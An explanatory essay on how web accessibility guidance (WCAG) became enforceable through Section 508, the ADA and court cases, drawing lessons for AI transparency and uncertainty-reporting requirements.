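# How web accessibility became an enforceable standard, and what AI transparency and uncertainty-reporting requirements can learn from it

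## Web accessibility, AI transparency and what makes a requirement enforceable

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites and apps so that disabled people can use them. It began in the 1990s largely as voluntary advice to web designers. Governments in the United States and Europe have since written much of that advice into law as numbered statements that a web page either meets or fails, and courts and purchasers rely on them too. Lawmakers are at an earlier stage with artificial intelligence. They have begun to make companies disclose facts about their AI systems, but how a system should report the chance that its answers are wrong is a harder question. Accessibility is a useful precedent for both because it turned the vague goal of making websites usable into requirements that a stranger can check, and its mixed results make it more useful as a precedent.

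Web accessibility affects many people. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability; Accessibility of Web Information and Services* (2024), a regulation for American state and local governments, puts the share of US adults with a vision, hearing, cognitive or manual-dexterity disability at 21.3 percent, and the share with a vision disability at 5.5 percent. Blindness gives the clearest examples because most designers think of a web page as something to look at.

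### How a blind person uses a web page

A screen reader is a program that turns the contents of a screen into synthesised speech, or into Braille on a device with small pins that rise and fall. WebAIM's *Visual Disabilities*, a guide from a web-accessibility group at Utah State University, explains that users can let the program read line by line from top to bottom, press the Tab key to jump between links and form controls, or skip from heading to heading. People who cannot see the pointer cannot use a mouse, so they do nearly everything on a computer with the keyboard.

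Skilled screen reader users work quickly. Ilya, an illustrative user in W3C's *Stories of Web Users* (2017), is chief accountant at an insurance company and listens to speech at a very high speed. Her screen reader announces headings, links and the tops of columns as well as the page's words. It gets all of this from the page's underlying code, so Ilya doesn't hear anything the designer left out of the code.

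A text alternative, or "alt text", is text that a designer attaches to an image in the code. Without it, a screen reader generally has nothing to read out, and a blind visitor cannot tell whether the image is a simple icon or a detailed graph. The Department of Justice cites a University of Washington study of about 10,000 mobile apps, which found that 23 percent gave no description for most of their image buttons. The right text depends on what the image is for. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* gives the example of a picture of the world used as a link, with the text alternative "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site. "Picture of the world" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell visitors where the link leads.

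Forms cause a different problem when their code doesn't link each label to its field. A sighted person can see that "Telephone number" belongs to the empty box beside it, but a screen reader user lands in a box with no name. In *Why Online Forms Are So Hard for Blind Users*, an article by Zuko, a company that sells form-analytics software, a blind user says, "You kind of have to guess." A wrong guess on a tax return or a benefits application can do much more harm than wasting time. The user tabs out of the field and back in, hoping that the screen reader will identify it.

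A keyboard trap is a part of a page that keyboard focus, the spot that will receive the next keystroke, can enter but cannot leave by keyboard. One example in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (Level A)* is a text editor in which Tab indents the current line instead of moving focus onward. W3C accepts such an editor if an instruction tells the user another way out. If there is no instruction and no other exit, a sighted visitor can use the mouse, but a blind visitor is stuck. This occasionally happens to Ilya, who then has to abandon the page. *5 most annoying website features I face*, written by a blind contributor to the British disability charity Scope, describes accessibility as the difference between using a website and leaving it.

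Some of these repairs are cheap. The Department of Justice points out that a designer can add alt text without specialised equipment. Many images still lack it, which suggests that its use depends less on technology than on whether anyone is required to add it.

### Guidelines, standards and laws

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international body that develops technical standards for the web, produces the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) through its Web Accessibility Initiative. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline sets a broad aim, such as providing text alternatives for non-text content, and has success criteria, which are statements that are either true or false of given content. W3C wrote the criteria to be testable,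 so that a program could check them or nearly all informed people would agree on the result. Each criterion has a level of A, AA or AAA, with A as the minimum. Whether a page meets WCAG depends only on the success criteria.

The word "Guidelines" in WCAG's title is a little misleading, because WCAG is a technical standard, a document that sets specific requirements. The Department of Justice's *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024), a fact sheet for readers without legal training, compares it to the building standards that set how wide a door must be or how steep a ramp can be.

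A standard is not binding by itself, and W3C cannot fine website owners. Laws do impose duties. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), for example, forbids state and local governments to exclude disabled people from their services. A government agency often connects a law to a standard by issuing a regulation, or rule, under powers that the legislature gave it. The Department of Justice did this in 2024, when its rule under the ADA made Level AA of WCAG 2.1 the measure for the websites and apps that states, counties and cities offer. Approval of WCAG 2.2 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can make this step easier elsewhere because, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025), it allows more countries to adopt that version formally. A successor, WCAG 3, is still a draft, and W3C (2026) expects it to need several more years of work.

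People often confuse conforming to a standard, which a website does, with complying with a law, which an organisation does. The US General Services Administration's *Compliance or Conformance* (2018) explains that in federal purchasing, agencies must comply with Section 508, the law on federal agencies' technology, while the products they buy or use must conform to the standards issued under it. European usage is similar. Organisations comply with the national laws that follow from the European Accessibility Act, and hidde.blog's *Two words that are often confused* explains that they sometimes demonstrate compliance by conforming to a standard.

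The Department of Justice gives two examples of how this difference matters in practice. Suppose text on a state park's web page has a contrast ratio (a measure of how far it stands out from its background) of 4.45 to 1, when WCAG requires 4.5 to 1. The page does not conform, but the state has not violated the rule if it can prove that such a small shortfall makes the information no harder for disabled people to access. Now suppose a county's app for buying tickets to its annual fair fully meets WCAG 2.1 Level AA, but one resident cannot use it because of a disability. The county must still offer that resident another way to buy a ticket, because its wider duties under the ADA apply even when the app conforms.

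### Two things to ask of an AI system

A transparency requirement is a duty to disclose specified information about an AI system to users, customers, regulators or the public. For example, a law might oblige an airline to tell travellers that the replies in its website's chat window come from a machine. Other disclosures cover the system's development, such as the data used to train it or the tests it went through before release.

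Uncertainty reporting means stating how likely an AI system's output is to be wrong. Suppose an app identifies a wild mushroom from a photograph as edible. Most people would leave the mushroom alone if the app added that the answer had a one in five chance of being wrong. That figure is useful only if about one in five such answers turn out to be wrong. Specialists call this match between stated confidence and actual results calibration. Measurements of a system's accuracy are also uncertain. If a developer advertises 92 percent accuracy based on a random sample of 200 photographs, chance alone leaves a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way, which an honest developer would mention.

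As with text alternatives, anyone can see whether the disclosure required by either duty is there, but judging its quality takes more work. An airline can put its notice on a page that nobody opens. A developer can print "80 percent sure" under every answer, much as a careless designer can use the word "image" as the text alternative for every image.

### From a need to an outcome

A requirement helps the person it is meant for through a chain of six steps. Someone has a need, a criterion expresses that need in a form others can check, and a law adopts the criterion. A test then shows whether a particular page or product meets the criterion, and an enforcer acts on failures. The last step is the outcome, which is what the person can do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

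Suppose a county health department posts its clinic's opening hours as a picture of a poster, without a text alternative. A blind resident needs to find out when the clinic is open, preferably without asking a relative. People who commented on the American rule described the loss of privacy that comes with constantly needing help, and called the extra time involved a "time tax". If the rule's drafters had misunderstood what the resident needs and instead required every county to publish a page about its commitment to accessibility, the county could have complied without changing the poster.

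Criterion 1.1.1 in WCAG is much harder to sidestep. Apart from listed exceptions such as pure decoration, non-text content must have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". The poster's purpose is to tell people the hours, so the hours must be in the text. Without the criterion, only the ADA's general ban on exclusion would remain. The county could argue that a telephone line is good enough and the resident could disagree, but neither could point to a sentence that settles the matter. American public bodies faced a version of this problem for decades. The Department of Justice has held since 1996 that the ADA covers their web content, but governments and businesses kept asking it to clarify what the ADA required of a website.

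A criterion is only advice unless a law requires people to meet it. A county short of money can agree with WCAG criterion 1.1.1 and still put the work off until next year. Many organisations told the Department of Justice that voluntary compliance with WCAG had not brought disabled people equal access. Enforceability also depends on the compliance date. The Department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the first deadline from April 2026 to April 2027, and until then only the ADA's older, general duties apply to the poster.

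Automated testing can also miss failures. A program that searches the page's code for images without a text alternative will catch the poster. If the county responds by adding the words "clinic poster", the program will no longer report a failure. A county that relies on the program alone will not discover that the resident still does not know when the clinic opens. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an American Airlines logo whose text alternative is "red, white, and blue bird". An automated test may pass it, whereas a person will recognise the logo and see that the text does not name the airline.

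A human tester would spot the mistake, but a correct report can be ignored for years unless someone can impose consequences for ignoring it. The Department of Justice has done so through enforcement actions that led to many settlements with state and local governments. Residents can also take legal action, and purchasing officers can reject products that do not conform.

Even then, the county might respond to pressure by deleting the poster. The page would conform, because a page without pictures cannot fail a criterion about pictures, but the blind resident would know no more than before. While still drafting WCAG 2.0, W3C acknowledged in *Understanding Conformance* (2007) that content may satisfy every success criterion and still not be usable by people with a wide variety of disabilities. It therefore recommended trials with disabled users in addition to the required tests.

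A requirement with one gap can still have some effect. A conscientious county will describe its poster even if no law requires it, and the Department of Justice expected that public bodies had made progress since 2010 with voluntary standards to guide them. But requirements exist mainly for organisations that would not otherwise act, and one gap is usually enough to make a requirement ineffective for them. The same applies to the mushroom app. If a law ordered every developer to print an error rate beside each answer, but nobody compared the printed rates with the actual errors, developers could print whatever they liked.

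### Dates, 1999 to 2026

Most of the dates in this history come from W3C and the Department of Justice. The dates for WCAG 1.0 and the Section 508 revision come from *What Is ISO/IEC 40500 for Web Accessibility* and *The Difference Between Accessibility Compliance and Accessibility Conformance*, both by the Bureau of Internet Accessibility, a company that sells accessibility services.

- May 1999: W3C publishes WCAG 1.0.
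- 11 December 2008: W3C publishes WCAG 2.0.
- 26 July 2010: The US Department of Justice gives advance notice of a web accessibility rule.
- 2017: Revised Section 508 standards require WCAG 2.0 Levels A and AA of US federal agencies.
- 26 December 2017: The Department of Justice withdraws its web accessibility rulemaking.
- 5 June 2018: W3C publishes WCAG 2.1.
- 2019: The European Union adopts the European Accessibility Act.
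- 5 October 2023: W3C publishes WCAG 2.2.
- 24 April 2024: The Department of Justice publishes its rule adopting WCAG 2.1 Level AA for state and local governments.
- 21 October 2025: W3C announces ISO's approval of WCAG 2.2.
- 20 April 2026: The Department of Justice extends the 2024 rule's deadlines to April 2027 and April 2028.

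## How the guidelines turned users' needs into pass-or-fail criteria

W3C took almost ten years to arrive at the criterion that a county's unlabelled poster fails. Its first attempt, the *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0 (WCAG 1.0)*, came out in May 1999. It had 14 guidelines and, by W3C's count, more than 60 checkpoints instead of success criteria. The checkpoints were instructions to designers, ranked by priority. A site that followed every Priority 1 checkpoint reached Level A, and one that also followed every Priority 2 checkpoint reached Double-A.

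Some checkpoints were close to being tests. Designers following checkpoint 2.1 had to make sure that information conveyed with colour was also available without it, which anyone can check by viewing the page in black and white. Under checkpoint 7.1, they had to avoid making the screen flicker, but only "until user agents allow users to control flickering". User agents are browsers and similar programs, so designers had to follow the browser market to know whether the checkpoint still applied. W3C also gave top priority to checkpoint 14.1: "Use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content."

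The drafters knew that the simple-language checkpoint would be difficult to write. In February 1999 Wendy Chisholm, one of the editors, told colleagues that the group now wanted it in Priority 1 instead of Priority 2 (her message is preserved in a reply by McCathieNevile, 1999). She was struggling to write an explanation that web authors couldn't use as an excuse to ignore the checkpoint, because it is hard to define "simple" in a way that lets anyone demonstrate it.

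### Principles, criteria and techniques

WCAG 2.0, which W3C finished in December 2008, has four layers: principles, guidelines, success criteria and techniques. *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2007), a guide that W3C's working group drafted alongside the standard, presents the four principles as conditions for using the web at all. The last principle, robustness, means that content must remain accessible as browsers and assistive technologies change. The principle that content must be perceivable leads to guideline 1.1 on text alternatives, then to criterion 1.1.1, and then to technique G94, which is to give an image a short text alternative that serves the same purpose.

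Anyone who wants to conform must meet the criteria, but the techniques are optional. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021) explains that the criteria don't mention particular technologies, and that separate documents give advice about specific ones. A "sufficient" technique is a documented way to meet a criterion, though a designer may use another. An "advisory" technique helps users but isn't enough to meet a criterion, sometimes because nobody can test it. A "failure" is a practice that W3C knows will violate a criterion, such as setting a text colour without setting a background colour.

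This separation lets W3C revise its technical advice often without changing the criteria. A designer working with a technology unknown in 2008 can still check whether an image has a text alternative. A government that has adopted the criteria doesn't have to amend its law each time W3C publishes a new technique.

The three levels sometimes address the same need with different degrees of strictness. For example, when a keyboard user moves to a button, Level AA prohibits the page from completely covering it with other content, such as a banner fixed to the bottom of the screen, while Level AAA prohibits covering any part of it.

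Later versions mostly added criteria. WCAG 2.0 had 61, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*. Version 2.1 added 17 in 2018. W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.1* illustrates one of these with a wheelchair user whose tablet is fixed to the chair, so apps need to work whichever way up the screen is. Version 2.2 added nine in 2023 and removed an obsolete one, for a total of 86. Content that conforms to 2.2 also conforms to the two earlier versions. The process is slow. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2 publication history* dates the first public draft to February 2020, more than three and a half years before the final text.

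### What "testable" meant

W3C defined "testable" in a supporting document, *Requirements for WCAG 2.0 Checklists and Techniques* (2003), not in WCAG itself. A technique was machine testable if a known algorithm could determine "with complete reliability" whether a designer had applied it. It was reliably human testable if people could inspect it and the working group believed that "at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the conclusion". Anything else was "not reliably testable". The document required every technique for meeting a success criterion to be testable, and in 2004 the working group extended this rule to all the success criteria themselves.

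The definition required only a belief that evaluators would agree, so nobody had to assemble evaluators and count their verdicts. Eighty percent agreement is also weaker than it sounds. If eight evaluators in ten pass a page and two fail it, two evaluators picked at random will give the same verdict only about 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). That rate could be acceptable to a designer looking for advice but might not be to a county defending itself in court.

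W3C (2005) kept the definition in a revised draft that May. A few days earlier, John Slatin, a member of the working group, had defended the figure in a W3C mailing-list message that Carlson (2016) later found in the archives. Slatin wrote that researchers generally considered 80 percent agreement adequate and 85 percent better, and that the group would find it difficult to claim reliability with anything lower.

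A year later, the April 2006 draft of WCAG 2.0 no longer gave the percentage. It said that people who understood the guidelines would get the same results "with high inter-rater reliability", a statistical term for agreement among independent judges. Christophe Strobbe asked the group to define "high". The group dropped the term rather than give a number, explaining that inter-rater reliability was a tougher standard than test-retest reliability, which concerns whether a repeated test gives the same result. Another commenter, Andrew Arch, pointed out that testers need to know how disabled people use the web as well as knowing WCAG. The May 2007 draft took up his point and said that people with that knowledge should get the same results "with a high level of confidence".

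By 2013 even people who had worked on the standard were unsure what had happened to the "8 of 10 testers" rule. MacDonald (2013), a consultant who remembered it from early drafts, asked the mailing list and could find nothing closer than a sentence in W3C's non-binding explanatory guide about a high level of confidence. Alex Li of Microsoft replied that the 80 percent was arbitrary and could as well have been 75 or 84.37. Gregg Vanderheiden, who had chaired the group, answered that every threshold in science is a convention of this kind. He added that the group had used the figure to decide which criteria to include, never to judge whether a website complied, and that naming a number made no sense because the group was not going to convene 10 or 50 experts every time it edited a sentence.

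The question came up again in 2016, when the group was discussing how to accept new criteria. Jason White said the old practice was for members to reach consensus that they were confident eight in ten informed evaluators would agree. Andrew Kirkpatrick disliked the figure because it felt like voting, and MacDonald (2016) confirmed that the figure appears in no binding document. White knew of no experiment that had checked the group's confidence, but there had been at least two. Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues (2010), in *On the Testability of WCAG 2.0 for Beginners*, tested the 80 percent rule with beginners. *Validity and Reliability of Web Accessibility Guidelines* reported no checkpoint that was definitively above 80 percent.

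Vanderheiden's explanation is a reasonable account of how a committee works. But it means that "testable" in WCAG is a prediction, by the people who wrote the criteria, that competent testers will agree. A regulator or judge will not learn from the standard how much competent testers normally disagree.

### Contrast, which a program can calculate

For some criteria the forecast is hardly needed. Criterion 1.4.3, at Level AA, sets the minimum that the state park's page narrowly missed, a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. The calculation uses relative luminance, which is brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour on a screen consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, and W3C's *Technique G18* gives the steps for turning them into a ratio:

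1. Divide each number by 255.
2. If the result is 0.04045 or less, divide it by 12.92. Otherwise add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise to the power of 2.4. Call the three results R, G and B.
3. Calculate the luminance, L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B.
4. Do the same for the other colour, then calculate (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker.

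Black text on white has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1, the highest possible. Two shades of grey text on a white page serve as a closer comparison. Web designers write these greys in base 16 as #767676 and #777777, where 76 stands for 118 and 77 for 119. All three numbers in a grey are equal and the three weights add up to 1, so L is the result of step 2.

| | #767676 | #777777 |
|---|---|---|
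| Red, green and blue | 118 | 119 |
| Divided by 255 | 0.4627 | 0.4667 |
| Luminance (L2) | 0.1812 | 0.1845 |
| 1.05 / (L2 + 0.05) | 4.54 | 4.48 |
| Result at 4.5 to 1 | Pass | Fail |

The greys are one step apart on a scale of 255. W3C doesn't allow rounding, so even a contrast ratio of 4.499 fails. Two testers who follow the steps on the same pair of colours will always agree.

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that the 4.5 to 1 threshold adapts an older recommendation of 3 to 1, meant for people with standard vision, to people with 20/40 vision. They see at 20 feet what others see at 40, which is typical at about age 80. Research had found that their contrast sensitivity is lower by a factor of roughly 1.5, so W3C multiplied the ratio by 1.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives about 7 to 1, the Level AAA threshold. W3C went no further because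 people with weaker sight usually have assistive technology that increases contrast. The 0.05 in the contrast formula accounts for ambient light, which makes even a black screen look slightly grey.

The drafters chose a type of user, estimated how much contrast sensitivity that user had lost, and set the minimum contrast ratio to compensate. The ratio is much more exact than the evidence behind it. A factor of "roughly 1.5" is too imprecise to show that text is readable at 4.54:1 but not at 4.48:1, though a pass-or-fail test needs a cutoff.

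A more serious criticism is that the formula measures the wrong thing. In *Safe on Paper*, the blogger pawn002 describes building a colour-contrast tool that spread through US federal agencies, and then coming to distrust its formula. The luminance ratio has no term for the size or weight of the letters, although both affect how easily people can read them, and pawn002 argues that it was not designed for current displays either. As a result, pawn002 says, some colour pairs meet the criterion even though people with low vision still struggle to read them. pawn002 prefers APCA, a newer formula that draws on more recent research into vision, but a team that followed APCA could breach regulations that rely on the old formula.

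W3C's guidance addresses part of this. The criterion accounts for text size, though the formula doesn't, by requiring a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1 for text of at least 18 points, or 14 points in bold. W3C largely concedes the point about thin lettering. Browsers may draw thin strokes much fainter than the colour in the code, so text can nominally pass but have far less contrast in practice. W3C encourages designers to exceed the minimum in such cases but doesn't require it. The number of false passes is less clear, since pawn002 gives no count.

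In May 2021 W3C corrected the formula's first constant from 0.03928 to 0.04045. This changed no test results, because no whole number divided by 255 falls between the two values. Replacing the formula would be harder, because some pages that organisations have already tested would go from pass to fail, and others from fail to pass. W3C has postponed that decision to WCAG 3. The current draft leaves the contrast measure blank and notes that the drafters assume it will take account of text size and weight.

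### Text alternatives, which need judgement

A program can check only part of Criterion 1.1.1. As with the county's poster, it can detect a missing text alternative but cannot assess whether the text is an adequate substitute.

The drafters changed the wording on what makes a text alternative adequate more than once. In the 2006 draft, text alternatives had to "convey the same information" as the image. In 2007 they had to present "equivalent information", and in the final standard they serve "the equivalent purpose". Gian Sampson-Wild, an accessibility consultant who was active in the working group for much of the period from 2000 to 2006, did not think people could agree on what was equivalent. Her List Apart article *Testability Costs Too Much* gives the example of a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants" on a website promoting the Australian state of Victoria. Several people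 who worked on the site thought the photograph conveyed no information and should have an empty text alternative. Others suggested "Guys chatting at work". Sampson-Wild chose "There is a wealth of opportunities for Business Migrants in Victoria".

The group replied that the criterion didn't require different people to write the same text, and that W3C provided test procedures to help people judge. According to a January 2007 entry in the group's public comment tracker, it had no specific criterion for the quality of alt text because nobody could measure it, and the text only had to be something that a person could construe as alt text. Sampson-Wild took this to mean that a designer could go back to writing "image" and pass.

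Jared Smith, in WebAIM's *Testability in WCAG 2.0*, was also sceptical. He challenged readers to find any image on any website for which eight out of ten experts would agree on the alternative text, and doubted that the working group's own members could agree on it for the W3C logo. A reader who signed as David M. objected that Smith had misunderstood what the experts needed to agree on. One person may describe a landscape as a village beside a river and another as a river with houses beside it, but each can accept the other's text as equivalent.

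David M. is right about that, and the distinction makes the criterion workable for many ordinary images. It doesn't help with the Victorian photograph. The specialists disagreed about whether that picture conveyed anything, so one tester would pass an empty text alternative and another would fail it. The draft of WCAG 3 separates the requirement that alternatives be available from the requirement that they be equivalent. Testers could then report the mechanical result by itself, but equivalence will be as hard to judge as before.

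### What the rule left out

Clear language was even harder to turn into a pass-or-fail criterion. Sampson-Wild traces the idea of testability to complaints, from 2000 onwards, that parts of WCAG 1.0 were so vague that designers ignored them. The checkpoint on clear and simple language was a prime example, and the working group removed it in April 2004.

On a conference call on 22 April, Sampson-Wild argued that the group risked excluding guidance that people found useful merely because it couldn't define that guidance in a testable way. She proposed dropping testability, and many members voted against her. The group then voted on whether every success criterion must be testable, and she cast the only vote against. A week later she lost her status as a member in good standing, for "non-participation", and on the next call the group adopted the rule unanimously. This is her own account. Smith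 thought she was carrying a grudge, but he found several of her arguments strong.

People with cognitive disabilities, such as difficulty with memory, reading or following a sequence of steps, lost the most. A screen reader can read out a properly coded benefits page to a blind person, but it does little for someone who hears the words and cannot follow them. According to A List Apart, the language checkpoint was the only one at WCAG 1.0's minimum level specifically for people with cognitive disabilities. The group also deleted other techniques that would have helped these users, from error prevention to summaries, or moved them to the advisory techniques or to Level AAA, which few sites attempt. Vanderheiden himself had warned that if every checkpoint needed a test, "life will be difficult in the realm of cognitive accessibility".

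Sampson-Wild and others lodged a formal objection. According to pawn002, more than 40 organisations signed one objection about cognitive and learning disabilities. W3C set up a task force, and the working group added a statement to WCAG 2.0 that the guidelines were not sufficient for people with cognitive disabilities. Version 2.2 still states that it will not address every need.

The working group argued that without testable criteria "people cannot tell when they have conformed". That is a strong argument for testability in any requirement that will be enforced, because it would be unfair to penalise a county for unclear prose if it had no way of knowing beforehand that the prose was unclear. Smith added that testable criteria are easier for lawmakers to adopt and for outsiders to check from a distance. He called abandoning testability altogether "a grave mistake", though he wanted the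 group to reconsider the 80 percent figure and the rule that every criterion must be testable.

Sampson-Wild's best reply was that the group didn't apply its own rule evenly. WCAG 2.0 has a guideline that pages should operate in "predictable" ways, and three of the group's members had recorded that words like "predictable" and "consistent" seemed untestable. She asked what was wrong with "clear" and "simple" if those words could stay. Her preferred alternative, the WCAG Samurai Errata, was less convincing. This unofficial set of corrections to WCAG 1.0 took up ten pages, compared with nearly 500 for the WCAG 2.0 documents, but a commenter pointed out that it didn't claim to cover cognitive disabilities either.

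The group could put advice that it couldn't test in the advisory techniques. But a designer can skip all of them and still conform, so they help only when the designer is already willing to follow them. WCAG 2.0 had no way to make an untestable requirement even partly binding.

In WCAG 2.2 the group recovered some of what had been lost by looking for parts of a cognitive need that a tester can observe. W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* gives the example of a supermarket assistant who can never remember a password. Under criterion 3.3.8, logging in must not depend on remembering or solving something unless the site provides an alternative or help, such as letting a password manager fill in the field. A tester can check in seconds whether the field accepts a pasted password. Other new criteria stop sites from asking for the same information twice in one process and keep help links in a consistent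 place. These criteria reduce how much users have to remember, but none addresses whether the text makes sense. The introduction to version 2.2, which Corpowid's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2* reproduces, mentions difficulty in agreeing on whether proposals were testable and leaves further work to future versions.

### The WCAG 3 draft

The draft of WCAG 3 that W3C published on 10 September 2026 uses core requirements, supplemental requirements and assertions instead of a single kind of criterion. A product conforms if it meets all the core requirements. Supplemental requirements are optional, because they go further or would be disproportionately burdensome to demand of everyone. Assertions are documented statements that an organisation follows a particular practice, such as training its staff or testing its site with disabled users.

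Clear language appears again under all three headings, 22 years after the group removed it. Explaining abbreviations and summarising any continuous text of 300 words or more are core requirements. Using common words, avoiding nested clauses and cutting unnecessary words are supplemental requirements. The drafters explain that a general list of common words would leave out terms that a particular audience knows, such as accounting terms on a site for accountants. They suggest, however, that policymakers could make the common-words requirement compulsory for public services and education. Under the third heading, an organisation can assert that it reviews its text for clear language before publication.

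To make that assertion, the organisation has to publish who is making it and when the review policy came into force. Keeping a copy of the policy, or a record of how many authors have been trained, is only recommended. In a March explainer, W3C (2026) accepts that independent testers cannot verify the work behind an assertion. They can check that the statement has the required parts, such as a date, a scope and a contact. An organisation could make a complete assertion about a review that achieves nothing. The statement does at least put a named person or body on record, which an advisory technique never did. An organisation also cannot use an assertion to make up for failing a core requirement. The working group hasn't decided whether conformance may ever depend on assertions.

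The draft also has six reporting tiers, each of which includes everything in the tiers before it.

| Tier | What a product must meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Core requirements that protect users from immediate injury or from undue financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk |
| 2. Foundational access | Core requirements whose failure can stop a disabled person from proceeding |
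| 3. Conformance | All remaining core requirements, whose failure hinders people |
| 4. Bronze | Some supplemental requirements and assertions about content |
| 5. Silver | More of the same |
| 6. Gold | Some assertions about the organisation |

Under WCAG 2, a page doesn't conform whether it fails one Level A criterion or twenty. The first two tiers proposed for WCAG 3 would let an organisation show that it had dealt with the most dangerous failures first. These tiers are still provisional. The working group hasn't settled how many supplemental requirements or assertions Bronze, Silver and Gold will require, and it is also considering a scoring system.

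Only the third tier is conformance in W3C's sense. The drafters plan to keep conformance separate from reporting and legal compliance by publishing a narrow, binding definition of it, with separate non-binding advice on reporting and for policymakers. That advice might, for example, recommend that regulators require organisations above a certain size to reach Silver. A law could then require clear-language reviews from a large public agency and less from a small shop, using the same definition of conformance for both.

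None of this will replace WCAG 2 soon. *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026), from the British charity AbilityNet, reported a plan to reach Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of drafting, at the end of 2027 and to finish the standard no earlier than 2028. Members of the working group were already doubtful in January 2026. According to draft minutes in HTML5 Accessibility's *Last Week in WAI #3* (2026), one member responded to the idea of reaching Candidate Recommendation within four years with "I'd sign up for that but I don't buy it", because so many exceptions and edge cases remained to be written. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, WCAG 2 will remain in force for several years after WCAG 3 is finished, which on the doubters' timetable means well into the 2030s.

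## How United States law came to rely on the guidelines

United States law came to rely on the guidelines by two routes. In the first, which predates WCAG 2 by eight years, Congress told federal agencies to buy accessible technology, and an expert body wrote a standard for those purchases. Meanwhile, in the second, disabled people asked courts to apply a general ban on discrimination to websites, long before any regulation defined an accessible website.

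### Section 508, a purchasing rule

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986 with no means of enforcement, then rewrote it in 1998. The new version requires federal agencies that develop, buy, maintain or use electronic technology to give disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's, unless doing so would be an undue burden. Congress left the technical details to the Access Board, a small federal agency that already wrote accessibility standards for buildings.

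The Board published its standards in December 2000, with 16 provisions for websites. Eleven were close to Priority 1 checkpoints in WCAG 1.0. The Board wrote the other five, including one requiring a way for users to skip repetitive navigation links. It left out the checkpoint on clear and simple language because it thought the requirement was worthwhile but too subjective to enforce. W3C's working group removed the same checkpoint more than three years later, for much the same reason.

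Because the Board had written its own text, the federal standards did not change when W3C replaced WCAG 1.0 in 2008. A company that sold software both to the government and to other customers then had to follow two overlapping sets of requirements. The Board had started a revision in 2006 but didn't finish it until January 2017. The revision incorporated Levels A and AA of WCAG 2.0 by reference, which gave a fixed, dated version of an outside document the force of law without reprinting it. The Board also applied most of the criteria to electronic documents and software. Agencies had a year to comply, and older content that met the 2000 standards didn't have to be updated until someone altered it.

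A purchasing rule applies before an inaccessible product can shut anyone out. A contracting officer can require WCAG 2.0 Level AA in a tender, so bidders know what to build. If nothing on the market meets every requirement, the agency must generally buy the product that comes closest. Federal agencies' own websites still fall well short of full conformance, and the rule doesn't cover a shop or a city council that sells nothing to the federal government.

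### The ADA and the question of a physical place

Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in 1990, before the first website existed, and the law doesn't mention the web. Title II covers state and local governments. Title III covers private businesses open to the public, and bans discrimination in the enjoyment of the goods and services "of any place of public accommodation". The law's examples of such places include hotels, bakeries and laundromats. Private plaintiffs who win under Title III can get a court order to fix the problem and recover their lawyers' fees, but they can't get damages, although some state laws let them collect money.

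In 2006 the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation of blind Americans, sued Target in the first major case against a retailer. Target's website lacked text alternatives, and customers needed a mouse to complete a purchase. Target argued that the ADA applied only to its shops. In *National Federation of the Blind v. Target*, a federal judge in California ruled that the Act covers the services "of" a place, not only services provided "in" it. Customers used the website to find shops, order photo prints and refill prescriptions for collection, so a barrier on the site could keep them from making full use of the shops. The judge let the claims about these services proceed but dismissed those about online services unconnected to the shops.

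The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled in 2008 before trial. Target agreed to pay $6 million to a class of Californians, to make its website accessible under guidelines attached to the settlement, and to let the Federation monitor the result. The connection the judge required between a website and a physical place became known as a "nexus".

The National Association of the Deaf sued Netflix in Massachusetts in 2011 because many of its streamed films and programmes had no captions. Netflix had no shops for its streaming service to be connected to, but in *National Association of the Deaf v. Netflix*, the judge ruled in 2012 that the service could itself be a place of public accommodation. He relied on an earlier health insurance case, in which an appeals court had noted that the ADA's list of public accommodations includes a "travel service". People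 bought travel by telephone and post in 1990, and the court thought it would be strange if the Act protected only customers who walked into the office. Netflix then agreed to caption all its streamed content by September 2014.

Donald Cullen, a deaf subscriber in California, made a similar complaint about Netflix and lost. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ADA didn't cover Netflix because its service had no connection with a physical place. The company had already promised captions nationwide, so Cullen's defeat made little difference to viewers, but it showed that whether the ADA applied to an online service could depend on which court heard the case.

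*Gil v. Winn-Dixie* tested how strong the nexus has to be. Juan Carlos Gil, a blind customer of the Winn-Dixie supermarkets in Florida, couldn't use the chain's website with his screen reader. Shoppers couldn't buy anything on the site, but they could order prescription refills to collect in store and link coupons to a loyalty card. After a trial in 2017, the judge found the website closely integrated with the shops and ordered Winn-Dixie to make it conform to WCAG 2.0. The company estimated that this would cost $250,000. It had spent millions of dollars building and rebuilding the site, and the judge didn't consider the repair an undue burden.

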